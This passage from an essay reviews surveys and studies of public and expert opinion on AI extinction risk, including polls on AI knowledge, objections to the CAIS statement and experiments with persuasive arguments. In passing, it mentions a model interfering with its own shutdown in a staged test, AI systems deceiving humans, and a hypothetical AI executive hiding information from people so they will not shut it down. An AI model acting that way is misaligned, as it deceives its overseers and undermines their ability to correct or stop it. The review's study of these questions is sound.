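Myers and Everett describe the inference as a "moral illusion" of intelligence. They also acknowledge that it doesn't strictly contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible combinations of intelligence and goals. Participants said what they thought was likely, but they weren't asked whether a brilliant AI with terrible goals could exist. Someone could expect most intelligent systems to be good and still accept that one might not be.

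The expectation may be correct for current products. Myers and Everett cite studies in which more capable AI models agreed more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this to developers' safety work, such as training models on human preferences and testing them for harmful behaviour. An equally capable model that hasn't had this training, or has had it removed, doesn't show the same moral alignment. People who credit intelligence would therefore be wrong about the cause. If they concluded that AI becomes safer simply by getting smarter, they might stop demanding the work that has made it safer so far.

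This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone produces morality. But a person can correctly predict that next year's leading chatbot will behave better than this year's without knowing why it will. The prediction is most likely to fail in the cases that worry alignment researchers, such as when a company cuts safety training to keep up with rivals, or when a system is so capable that existing methods no longer work on it.

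Myers and Everett accept that more capable models have more moral competence, but they doubt that safety training gives a model real concern for people. Safety training rewards behaviour that people approve of, and a model can learn that behaviour without caring about anyone. Participants may have taken "concerned with avoiding harm" to mean only that an AI reliably avoids harm. Whether a model cares or only behaves well matters in situations that the training didn't cover, where an unintended goal could affect what it does.

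Some philosophers would defend the inference from greater intelligence to greater morality. Socrates argued that nobody knowingly does wrong, and Kant grounded morality in reason. If they are right that understanding moral truth motivates an agent to act on it, greater intelligence should lead to better behaviour.

Bostrom objects that an agent could have other desires strong enough to override any such motivation. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a forum post, replies that developers can't program values directly into an AI, but have to train it and accept whatever values emerge. This shows that developers can't be sure of installing a particular desire, but a trained system could still have strong desires of its own, including ones nobody wanted.

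Armstrong argues against these philosophers by asking how strong a chess computer would have to become before it started to feed hungry people. The comparison is slightly unfair because a general AI, unlike a chess program, would have a great deal of information about hunger. But the philosophers still have to explain how that information would make the AI care. Hume argued that no set of facts about how the world is can establish how it ought to be, and many philosophers still agree.

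Myers and Everett don't claim to settle this debate, but they think it is risky to count on intelligence for safety while there are strong arguments that it won't provide any.

### Why a smarter AI can seem both more trustworthy and more dangerous

People mostly didn't rate an AI as less dangerous when they expected it to be more moral, as we would expect if this inference reassured them. In Study 2a, intelligence had no detectable effect on how dangerous the characters seemed. The table gives the effect of the breakthrough in Studies 2b and 3 as Cohen's d, with a minus sign for a decrease.

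| | OmegaAI, Study 2b | OmegaAI, Study 3 | Tom, Study 2b | Tom, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.22 |
| Danger | -0.17 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The small decrease in perceived danger for OmegaAI in Study 2b is weak evidence. It was statistically significant, but the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.98, so the data fitted "no change" about as well as "some change". In Study 3, participants expected a smarter OmegaAI to be clearly more dangerous, and also more trustworthy. Across all nine studies, higher intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in four and less dangerous in two, and had no clear effect in three.

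Studies 2b and 3 gave participants much the same story, so the form of the question may explain why the results differed. In Study 2b, participants first rated a very unintelligent OmegaAI, which they may have considered dangerous because it would make mistakes. They may then have given the superhuman version a similar rating because they considered its power dangerous. In Study 3, participants rated only the change.

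Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence increases an agent's capacity for harm but also leads people to expect more moral motivation, which makes the agent seem safer. The answers in Study 3 fit this explanation. Among participants who expected the same change in moral competence, those who expected moral motivation to rise by ten points more on the slider expected about 6.6 points more trustworthiness and 3.6 points less danger. Participants who expected more moral competence didn't expect less danger, and among participants with the same expectations about motivation, those who expected more competence expected slightly less trustworthiness. These are correlations, and people who like AI may have given favourable answers to all the questions.

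Seeing a superhuman AI as both trustworthy and dangerous is also less strange if "trustworthy" means "reliable", because people can trust it to calculate correctly and still fear what it could do. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality, and a single question about trustworthiness can't measure them separately.

None of the participants read an alignment argument, so nobody knows whether people who link intelligence with morality are harder to persuade. These people have a reason to reject the fourth premise, but many of them may already think superhuman AI would be dangerous. If so, they could accept the argument's conclusion without accepting that premise.

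## Are people who know more about AI more worried about it?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If that is also true of the public, people who know more about AI should worry more. This holds in some surveys but not in others, and the result depends largely on what the researchers counted as knowledge.

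### A test of what AI can do

The best evidence that people who know more about AI worry more about it is a survey that the polling firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm questioned 2,000 US adults online, reaching them by text message and through a panel, and weighted the answers to match the population.

For each of 16 things an AI system might do, respondents said that AI could already do it, estimated how many years it would take, or said it never would. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, and that it can't run a successful company or feel genuine emotions. Just under half gave the answer scored as correct on whether AI can deceive humans, and fewer did on whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. The pollsters put 24% of people in a high-scoring group (12 to 16 correct answers), 61%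 in a moderate group (8 to 11) and 15% in a low group (0 to 7).

Respondents also read a description of superhuman AI, which the pollsters defined as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They then rated possible benefits as reasons to develop it and possible risks as reasons not to.

| View of superhuman AI | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
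|---|---|---|---|
| Potential human extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates it is a good reason not to | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Solving major scientific challenges is a good reason to develop it | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death is a good reason to | 55% | 60% | 55% |
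| Nobody should develop it, at least until it is shown to be safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |

Across the survey's six risks, high scorers were on average 25 percentage points more likely than low scorers to see a good reason not to build superhuman AI. They don't simply dislike AI, since across the six benefits they were also 8 points more likely to see a good reason to build it. For expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts, 91% of high scorers called curing diseases a good reason to develop it, compared with 68% of low scorers.

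The extinction figures show how many respondents consider extinction a good or bad reason not to develop AI, not how likely they think it is. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still call it a good reason, because so much is at stake. Another 23% of all respondents called it a bad reason, and some of them may only have meant that it won't happen. Respondents could also easily misread the phrase "a very bad reason not to develop."

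Few respondents expected AI to advance quickly from expert-level to superhuman, even though the pollsters had told them that many AI researchers think this could take months or even weeks, because expert-level systems could speed up their own improvement. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five, which also suggests that people imagine a gap of years.

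### People who call themselves experts

In the same survey, people who said they knew a lot about AI showed nearly the opposite pattern. Support for unrestricted development was highest among people who work in AI or machine learning (52%) and those who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert (46%). It was 39% among technology workers, daily users of AI, and people who scored low on the test.

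Forecasts differ in the same way. Among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 36% thought something would prevent the development of superhuman AI, compared with 17% of those who claimed a basic understanding. On the test, low scorers were more likely to think so than high scorers (31% compared with 15%).

Scoring well is evidently different from feeling knowledgeable. Among high scorers, 45% said they had a basic understanding of AI and 35% a working knowledge, so at most 20% called themselves advanced or expert. As many as 28% of low scorers could have done so.

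Some self-described experts are probably overconfident. Overconfidence is a less convincing explanation for AI workers, who presumably know a good deal about AI, though their jobs also depend on it. The published results don't include AI workers' test scores or the number who took part, and a sample of 2,000 adults is unlikely to contain many. If there were 100, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way.

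Some AI workers also gave contradictory answers. Slow, heavily regulated development had even more support among them than unrestricted development, which 52% backed, so some must have backed both. This would happen if respondents tended to agree with whatever a pollster suggested. The overlap makes the 52% a doubtful measure of how many AI workers oppose regulation.

Members of the public who used generative AI more were also less worried in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. They were less likely to agree that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous than those without it. Using AI may reassure people, but people who were never worried also have less reason to avoid it.

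### Does the test measure knowledge?

Two items on the Future of Life Institute's test are close to claims that alignment researchers are trying to establish. The pollsters counted it as true that current AI can deceive humans and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who believes both has an obvious reason to think superhuman AI might become impossible to control, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with the alignment researchers' argument.

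Suppose two people get the same ten of the other 14 items right. One also says that AI can already deceive people and resist shutdown, so they score 12 and count as a high scorer. The other says that it can't do either, so they score 10 and count as a moderate scorer. They are in different groups only because they disagree about whether AI can already behave in ways that alignment researchers fear.

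Whether AI can deceive people or resist shutdown is a less straightforward question than whether it can translate. A person might accept that chatbots state falsehoods but think that deception requires an intention to mislead. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a September 2025 poll in which 47% of 353 Americans said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has no intentions, while 37% said it does. Similarly, two people who know that a model interfered with its own shutdown in a staged test could reasonably disagree about whether AI "already can" resist shutdown.

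This overlap probably inflates the link between score and worry, but the link doesn't seem to depend on it. If it did, high and low scorers should differ most about losing control of AI. They differ by 25 points on AI becoming impossible to control, but by 27 points on power becoming concentrated in whoever creates it, which could happen with a perfectly obedient AI. The Institute could check by rescoring the test without the two items.

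Inattention is another possible explanation. One online survey in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) opened with a simple sum about a dozen eggs, and 84 of 1,090 people (about 8%) got it wrong. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, someone who clicked at random would get only a few of the 16 items right and land in the low group. They would also call extinction a good reason about a third of the time, since two of the six possible answers say so.

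Carelessness could explain part of the gap between low and moderate scorers, but probably not all of it. If the other low scorers answered like moderate scorers, about half of the low group would have to click at random to bring the extinction figure down from 65% to 48%. That is 8% of the whole sample, which is entirely possible. But the same amount of random clicking would also reduce support for ending disease, ageing and death from 60% to about 46%, and the actual figure was 55%.

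The campaign run by the survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, also benefits from a finding that informed people want tighter rules. In its summary of the survey, the institute accuses AI companies of hampering efforts to create meaningful guardrails and says that the public has given policymakers a clear mandate. It also says that respondents "cite" extinction as a top reason not to develop AI, but they were rating a list that the pollsters had written, and all six risks of superhuman AI on it got between 61% and 66%.

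None of this makes the figures false, and the pollsters did tell respondents that AI has both supporters and critics. A poll of 1,330 US adult citizens, conducted in February and March 2026 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, also supports the Institute's overall picture of public opinion, though not its comparison of high and low scorers. In the Annenberg poll, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, and 17% expected a positive effect. The Institute's comparison contains at least one error, because the high scorers' positions on developing expert-level AI add up to 109%.

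### A different test with the opposite result

Tully and colleagues mainly studied whether people who understand AI are keener to use it. Most people assume they are. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

The researchers measured AI literacy with factual questions. For one test, they had Claude and ChatGPT write a multiple-choice question on each of the 17 areas of competence in a published list. In one study, 1,000 people recruited through Prolific took this test and rated how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make humans obsolete, make us lose our humanity, or make people lose the ability to connect with each other.

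People who knew less about AI tended to be more afraid of it. Each additional correct answer was associated with 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale, so someone with 15 correct answers would be about half a point less afraid, on average, than someone with ten. The published statistics imply a weak correlation of about -0.11, in the opposite direction to the Future of Life Institute's result.

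The low scorers in this study also thought AI was less capable, but they were slightly more interested in AI products. Tully and colleagues attribute this interest to awe, arguing that people who don't understand how a machine can do something that seems to require human feelings find it magical. In a sample of 1,006 adults matched to the US population, those with lower scores were more willing to let AI, instead of a human, come up with a funny story or suggest what to do on a date. But in another study, when the tasks required only abilities that people readily believe machines have, such as calculation, those with higher scores were more willing to use AI.

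People can be afraid of AI and still want to use it, so the popularity of chatbots is a poor measure of how worried they are.

Several differences could reconcile this study with the Future of Life Institute's survey. The questions were different, and a calm person may still think the possibility of extinction is a good reason not to build something. The study's 17-question test covered general competence with AI, while the Institute asked what AI can do and gave credit for believing that it can deceive people. Tully and colleagues submitted their paper in May 2024, more than a year before the Institute's survey, so the respondents had different AI systems in mind.

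Tests of AI literacy also measure more than knowledge of AI. In another of their studies, scores on the 17-question test had a correlation of 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. *A double-edged impact of AI literacy on consumers’ willingness* instead measures AI literacy by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I can evaluate the pros and cons of using artificial intelligence". That is closer to confidence than to knowledge, and in the Future of Life Institute's survey the two differed in how they related to worry about AI.

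### What specialists think

AI experts are more positive about AI than the public on most measures, which suggests that knowing more about AI does not in itself make people worry. Wiblin describes this as a consistent pattern in Pew's surveys of more than 5,000 US adults and 1,000 AI experts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI (2025)* cites another comparison, in which US voters considered large-scale risks to society more likely and more serious than AI experts did.

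In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of such differences. In spring 2021, they surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students who had just finished a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech. On a five-point scale, the students supported the use of AI more strongly than the public did, by 1.17 points. Despite this enthusiasm, they were also slightly more in favour of managing AI carefully, by 0.28 points, and their support for government regulation hardly differed from the public's (0.02 points).

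The students differed from the public in much more than their knowledge of AI. They were younger and less suspicious of technology in general, and 81% of them were male. Within the public sample, the four values that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured (individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology) were good predictors of opinion. Their statistical model explained 26% of the variation in how much people expected society to benefit from AI when it included these values, and 11% when it didn't.

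The comparison has a similar flaw to the Future of Life Institute's test. The study measured scepticism about technology partly by whether people agreed that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", and anyone who agrees with that will probably expect less benefit from AI. The study also predates ChatGPT and covered policing, medicine, jobs, self-driving cars, weapons and personalized content, not superhuman AI. Only about 12% of the students worked directly in AI.

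A survey by Field asked separately about knowledge of machine learning and knowledge of alignment research. It went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their familiarity with four concepts from each area and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

All the respondents knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives that 21% as the share who had heard of the concept, which understates experts' familiarity with it.

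People who knew the alignment concepts were less likely to think of AI as a controllable tool. One concept was scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

In Field's survey, people less familiar with safety concepts tended to be less concerned, but the correlations were weaker than Field's phrase "strongly correlated" suggests. The strongest was -0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and trusting the off switch, which means that familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers about the off switch. Familiarity had almost no correlation with agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, as 77% of respondents did.

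Even the -0.30 correlation may mostly reflect about ten people, the AI safety researchers who made up roughly 9% of respondents. They know these terms from their work. On a five-point scale, their average agreement with the statement about turning AI off was 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a correlation of about -0.3 between being a safety researcher and agreeing with that statement. Most of these researchers had taken part in the fellowship programme that supported Field's survey, so they were not a random selection.

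### Would teaching people about AI change their views?

Field's data don't show whether people became worried before or after they read about alignment. Worried people may seek out alignment research, and sometimes make a career of it, while sceptics may see no point in learning the vocabulary. The Future of Life Institute's survey has the same problem. High scorers thought about AI's long-term effects more often than others, and they may have learned what AI can do because they were already uneasy about it.

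Education may also explain why high scorers worried more. In the Institute's survey, 53% of high scorers were college-educated, compared with 22% of low scorers. If test scores made no difference, but college-educated people were 20 points more likely than others to call extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, the gap between high and low scorers would be 0.31 × 20, or about 6 points. The actual gap was 31 points, which education alone could produce only if every college-educated person called extinction a good reason and nobody else did. But high scorers also tended to be older and richer, and the effects of several small differences could add up. The published results don't adjust for education, age or income.

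Field included a small experiment that randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None had a statistically significant effect on opinions. But only 87 people reached the experiment, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, Field could reliably have detected only a very large effect, of about d = 0.85.

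People who have never thought much about AI risk may be easier to influence than Field's experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* reports a survey at a Harvard book talk, where audience members who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to raise their risk estimates more. The survey had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend.

What people are taught about AI probably matters as much as how much they learn. Among Field's experts, those who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialized statistical model, were more likely to say that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about (a correlation of 0.28). Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (-0.23). A course in statistics might well push opinion in the opposite direction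 from a course in alignment.

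## What reasons do people give for rejecting the claim that AI could cause extinction?

In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey of 2,407 US adults, weighted to match the population, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed (Rethink Priorities, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, 2023).

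Rethink Priorities found that only 13% of people put the probability of extinction at zero, so at least half of those who disagreed with the statement must still have thought there was some chance of it.

### What people wrote

For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities put the statement to 1,101 new respondents from Prolific, asked them to explain their answers briefly, and analysed the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted these into themes and another checked the sorting. An answer could count towards several themes, but only if the person had stated each one explicitly. For example, writing that AI was nothing to worry about didn't count as saying that it wouldn't cause extinction.

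| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | No premise |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | The conclusion |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | In some answers, fast progress |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | That AI could resist control |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | No premise |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% | Real intelligence, or a motive |
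| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | No premise |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | The ability to act in the world |

Rethink Priorities' press release gives 7.9% for "not a threat yet", but in the full study that figure is the share who mentioned both this theme and other priorities.

The percentages are rough because the respondents were volunteers with a median age of 30, and the researchers didn't weight the answers. Even a random sample of 342 people would have a margin of error of about five points on the largest figure.

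### Which premises the objections deny

People who wrote that AI wasn't a threat yet were mostly describing the AI of 2023, not predicting slow progress. One person couldn't get Siri to take down text messages reliably and concluded that "we're not close to this". Another had written a paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity and noted that 39 years had passed. A few made widely varying forecasts. One expected no such threat "within the next century", while another thought AI might reach that level of concern "in a few years", which is compatible with very fast progress.

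A person who thinks AI doesn't deserve attention now because it isn't dangerous now has to assume either that it won't become dangerous soon or that there will be time to act once it does. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many respondents seemed to think this inference needed no explanation.

Those who expected humans to stay in control often reasoned that programmers specify what AI does. "It will only do as programed," one wrote. Another argued that companies clearly control their AI because they can filter out illegal and sexual content. But a company can block some of a system's answers without having chosen the system's goals. Fewer people expected regulation to keep AI safe. They may accept that unregulated AI would be dangerous, so they are closer to the statement's signatories than to someone who thinks a machine can't disobey.

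About 17 people wrote that AI wasn't capable of causing harm, usually because it wasn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough. One of them doubted that AI would have a reason to take over, since it has no emotions. This conflicts with the claim of instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on an AI having emotions. The researchers didn't count the lack of a motive as a separate theme, so we don't know what share of people gave that reason.

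No respondent claimed in the published answers that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be too moral to harm us. This is surprising, because Myers and Everett found that people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. Perhaps respondents were picturing chatbots and did not consider what a superhuman AI would value. Or they might assume that intelligence brings goodness but not have thought to write it down.

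### Priorities, benefits and distrust

The most common objection was that other problems are higher priorities, and the statement's wording probably explains much of this. It mentions pandemics and nuclear war, and many respondents denied that AI was as serious. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Someone who thinks this might still support strict rules for AI. Others brought up threats the statement doesn't mention, particularly climate change. In the younger half of the sample, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers hadn't predicted it and wanted a larger study to confirm it.

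Some people may rank AI below nuclear war because they think AI is weak, but people who take the danger seriously often give it a low priority too. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). About nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two. The "don't care" in the title somewhat overstates this result, because a limit of two issues leaves little room for AI after the cost of living and health care.

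Academic critics make a more developed version of this objection, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call the Distraction Argument in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*. Most of the lay respondents said more simply that other threats are worse or closer. An experiment reported by the University of Zurich in 2025 found that talk of extinction doesn't make people forget AI's present harms, which counts against the objection if that is the worry behind it.

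Some people who wrote about AI's benefits thought it could improve our chances of survival, and others disliked the pessimism. One compared AI's destructive power to that of nuclear weapons but was still optimistic about using AI well.

Some people distrust those giving the warning. Rethink Priorities doesn't list this as a theme. Its science-fiction theme comes closest, with one respondent suggesting that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes one speaker who attributes the warnings to male status anxiety. Another speaker accepts that AI could cause extinction but considers this less bad than a biological catastrophe, which could leave nothing on Earth to take our place.

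Distrust can also make people more worried. In a June 2025 survey, 9% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high said their main reason was that they didn't trust AI or technology companies (Pew Research Center, 2025). A campaigner who convinces people that AI companies are dishonest might therefore increase their concern about AI while making them suspicious of warnings from those companies. Rethink Priorities notes that the effect of different messengers would be easy to test experimentally.

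### How much of the disagreement is about capability?

Three of the themes directly concern what AI can do: that it isn't a threat yet, isn't capable of harm, or has no body. Their shares add up to 27.2%, but some people mentioned more than one, so the share who mentioned at least one is between 21.6%, the largest of the three, and 27.2%. If the same proportions held for the 26% who disagreed in the representative survey, only about 6% or 7% of American adults would reject the statement and give AI's limited abilities as a reason.

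Many who wrote only that AI wouldn't cause extinction may also have been thinking of its abilities. Counting all of them raises the maximum share to 50.6%. At least 49% of those who disagreed mentioned neither AI's limits nor the implausibility of extinction.

These figures count only the people who raised an objection, and more people may believe it. Eom and colleagues found that 42% of Americans agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to, but only 8.8% of Rethink Priorities' respondents mentioned human control. The samples and questions differ, but people writing a sentence or two will usually leave out most of what they believe.

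Doubts about AI's intelligence don't reliably reassure people either. In a poll reported by Android Central in November 2025, 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% said both (61 + 63 − 100). Both could be true, since an AI no smarter than a person could still be hard to control if there were millions of copies of it. Or respondents may have agreed with most of what they read, since several other predictions about AI got similar majorities.

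### Have the reasons changed as AI has improved?

Someone who dismissed the risk in 2023 because Siri couldn't take dictation might need a different reason today. No later survey seems to have categorized people's reasons for rejecting extinction risk, so it isn't clear whether they have changed.

Pew came closest to asking this in June 2025, when it surveyed 5,023 adults and asked for the main reason behind their ratings of AI's risks and benefits. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports that 57% rated the risks to society as high or very high and 6% rated them as low or very low. Pew asked only half the sample to explain their risk ratings. That half included 119 people who gave low ratings, too few for Pew to analyse their reasons. The question also covered every kind of risk, so the 6% can't be compared with the 26% who disagreed with the statement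 about extinction.

About 17% of people who rated the risks as high mentioned control as a reason for alarm, including 9% who wrote about AI taking over. Their most common reason, given by 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. An AI could do this without being especially intelligent or having any goals.

YouGov had an AI interviewer ask more than 1,100 US adults what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. They wanted AI to stay firmly under human control, whereas the people in the 2023 study who mentioned control mostly assumed that we already have it or always will. The YouGov participants had volunteered to chat with an AI, so they don't represent the public, and they weren't asked about extinction.

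### What AI researchers objected to

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the alignment argument. Nearly all had submitted papers to leading machine-learning conferences. Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and explained that engineers struggle to express such wishes in mathematics. Gates then asked about the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

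Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the claim valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Some thought engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of development or catch it in testing. Others said that humans have alignment problems too, or that AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned, a point Thorstad also makes with an example about green tea.

In the next part of Gates's story, the AI executive realizes that people may shut it down, so it leaves information out of a memo to win their approval. Researchers who rejected the claim that intelligent systems would have such incentives mostly said that developers wouldn't design the systems' objectives that way, or that humans or other AI systems would supervise them.

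Researchers and members of the public both expected people to stay in control, but for different reasons. Many lay respondents thought machines are controllable by nature. The researchers expected engineers to keep AI under control through design, testing and supervision. Explaining that AI is trained rather than programmed would challenge the lay view, but the researchers already knew this. To change the researchers' minds, someone would have to show that tests can miss a dangerous goal or that supervision can fail.

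Doubts about capability were common among the researchers too. At some point in the interview, 30 of them said that AI able to replace all human jobs would never exist, although nine of the 30 also estimated when it might arrive. Only 11 of the 97 said that AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks, but the researchers hadn't just read a sentence comparing it to nuclear war. The numbers are approximate because Gates didn't ask everyone the same questions and one person sorted most of the answers.

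Field had a language model pick out the main objections in 42 of the transcripts, then used them to write the statements for the survey of AI experts. Among those experts, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 42% that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. We can't conclude from the 37% that experts are more likely than the public to think AI has no motive, because Field's respondents only had to agree with a statement, while Rethink Priorities' respondents had to think of the objection themselves.

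Some of Field's experts also objected to extrapolating from past trends. One argued against assuming that scaling will continue, noting that if transistors kept shrinking at their historical rate, they would eventually be smaller than the smallest length that makes sense in physics. None of the lay answers that Rethink Priorities published mentions computing power or training data.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

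Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they disagree, and may come up with a reason when a researcher asks for one. For example, someone who dislikes gloomy predictions might reject the claim immediately, then write that AI is only a program because that sounds more respectable. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that people who were less lonely and less neurotic tended to have more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. This doesn't prove that personality shapes opinions about AI, but if it does, few people would think to mention their personality in a survey.

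A person can also have several reasons, each enough on its own. Suppose someone believes that AI will always obey its programmers and that climate change is more urgent, but gives only the first reason. If they were persuaded that AI can disobey, they would still disagree because they think climate change is more urgent.

The most common reason therefore isn't necessarily the most important one to answer. Belief in human control might be why most of the 8.8% who mentioned it disagreed, while many of the 36% who mentioned other priorities might have disagreed even without that reason. Rethink Priorities suggests correcting people's misconceptions and seeing whether their attitudes change. For example, sceptics could be taught how AI is trained. If those who cited human control changed their minds no more often than the others, their belief in control probably wasn't why they disagreed.

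## Do arguments, forecasts and events change people's minds?

Nobody seems to have tested whether arguments about AI make people more worried by changing what they believe about intelligence or the speed of progress. Researchers have shown people whole arguments, headlines or forecasts and recorded whether they became more worried. Testing the role of those beliefs requires measuring them as well as the worry, and very few studies have done both.

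### Short written arguments

In 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of whom took part in the main poll. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

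In the main poll, 65% of respondents gave the same probability both times, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, among people whose average estimate was 24%.

Some of these changes probably weren't due to persuasion. Part of the sample answered with a slider, and anyone who has forgotten their first answer will struggle to select the same number again. Such errors should raise answers about as often as they lower them. In a sample of 500, roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the arguments had any effect.

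One of the eleven texts was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was among the three worst at raising people's estimates, yet respondents rated it the third most compelling. Perhaps they were rating whether the claim was true, and this one is easy to believe. People's ratings of the real arguments also often didn't match the changes in their estimates. One person gave an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

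Counterarguments had a larger effect. In the first poll, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't move. If people had moved up or down at random, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 80 polls. In later polls without the objections, estimates rose overall. AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to see the objections, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, experiments that present only one side may not show how people respond in ordinary life, where those who hear about AI risk usually hear from sceptics too.

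The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example because AI provides catastrophic tools or because change comes too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as AI as a second intelligent species, came next. People who think AI can only do what humans tell it to can easily accept the first kind, since careless humans are enough to cause the disaster, but to accept the second they would have to believe that machines can have goals of their own. The ranking is uncertain because each argument had only about 45 readers. At that size 20% is nine people, so the order could have changed if a few people had answered differently.

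The appeal to expert opinion did worst. A reader of the post offered a better explanation than distrust of experts. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, so a respondent who had just written 24% would have a good reason to lower their estimate.

AI Impacts asked respondents whether they understood the argument, but not what they believed about intelligence or growth.

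Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, came closer to teaching those beliefs. He asked 100 people in the United States, 20 of them friends and relatives, to each read one of four texts. One text defined intelligence as whatever lets an agent choose actions that achieve its goals, then explained instrumental convergence with the example of an AI that designs a nuclear power plant. Another presented experts' views, a third gave an analogy about superintelligence, and the fourth told a story in which people gradually lose control.

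Overall, 79% said the reading had made them more concerned. The story raised concern the most, by an average of 1.88 on Wilson's scale, and the text on instrumental convergence raised it the least, by 1.24. Wilson calls this comparison tentative, and it doesn't match his experience of talking to sceptics, where he had found a brief explanation of instrumental convergence effective.

The 79% is hard to interpret because there was no control group and Wilson never measured concern beforehand. He asked people afterwards how the text had affected them, which makes "more concerned" the obvious answer. The differences between texts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The effect size Wilson cites as evidence that the texts shifted concern (Cohen's f = 0.228) measures only how much the four groups differed from one another. It would be zero if all four texts had raised concern equally.

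### A book talk at Harvard

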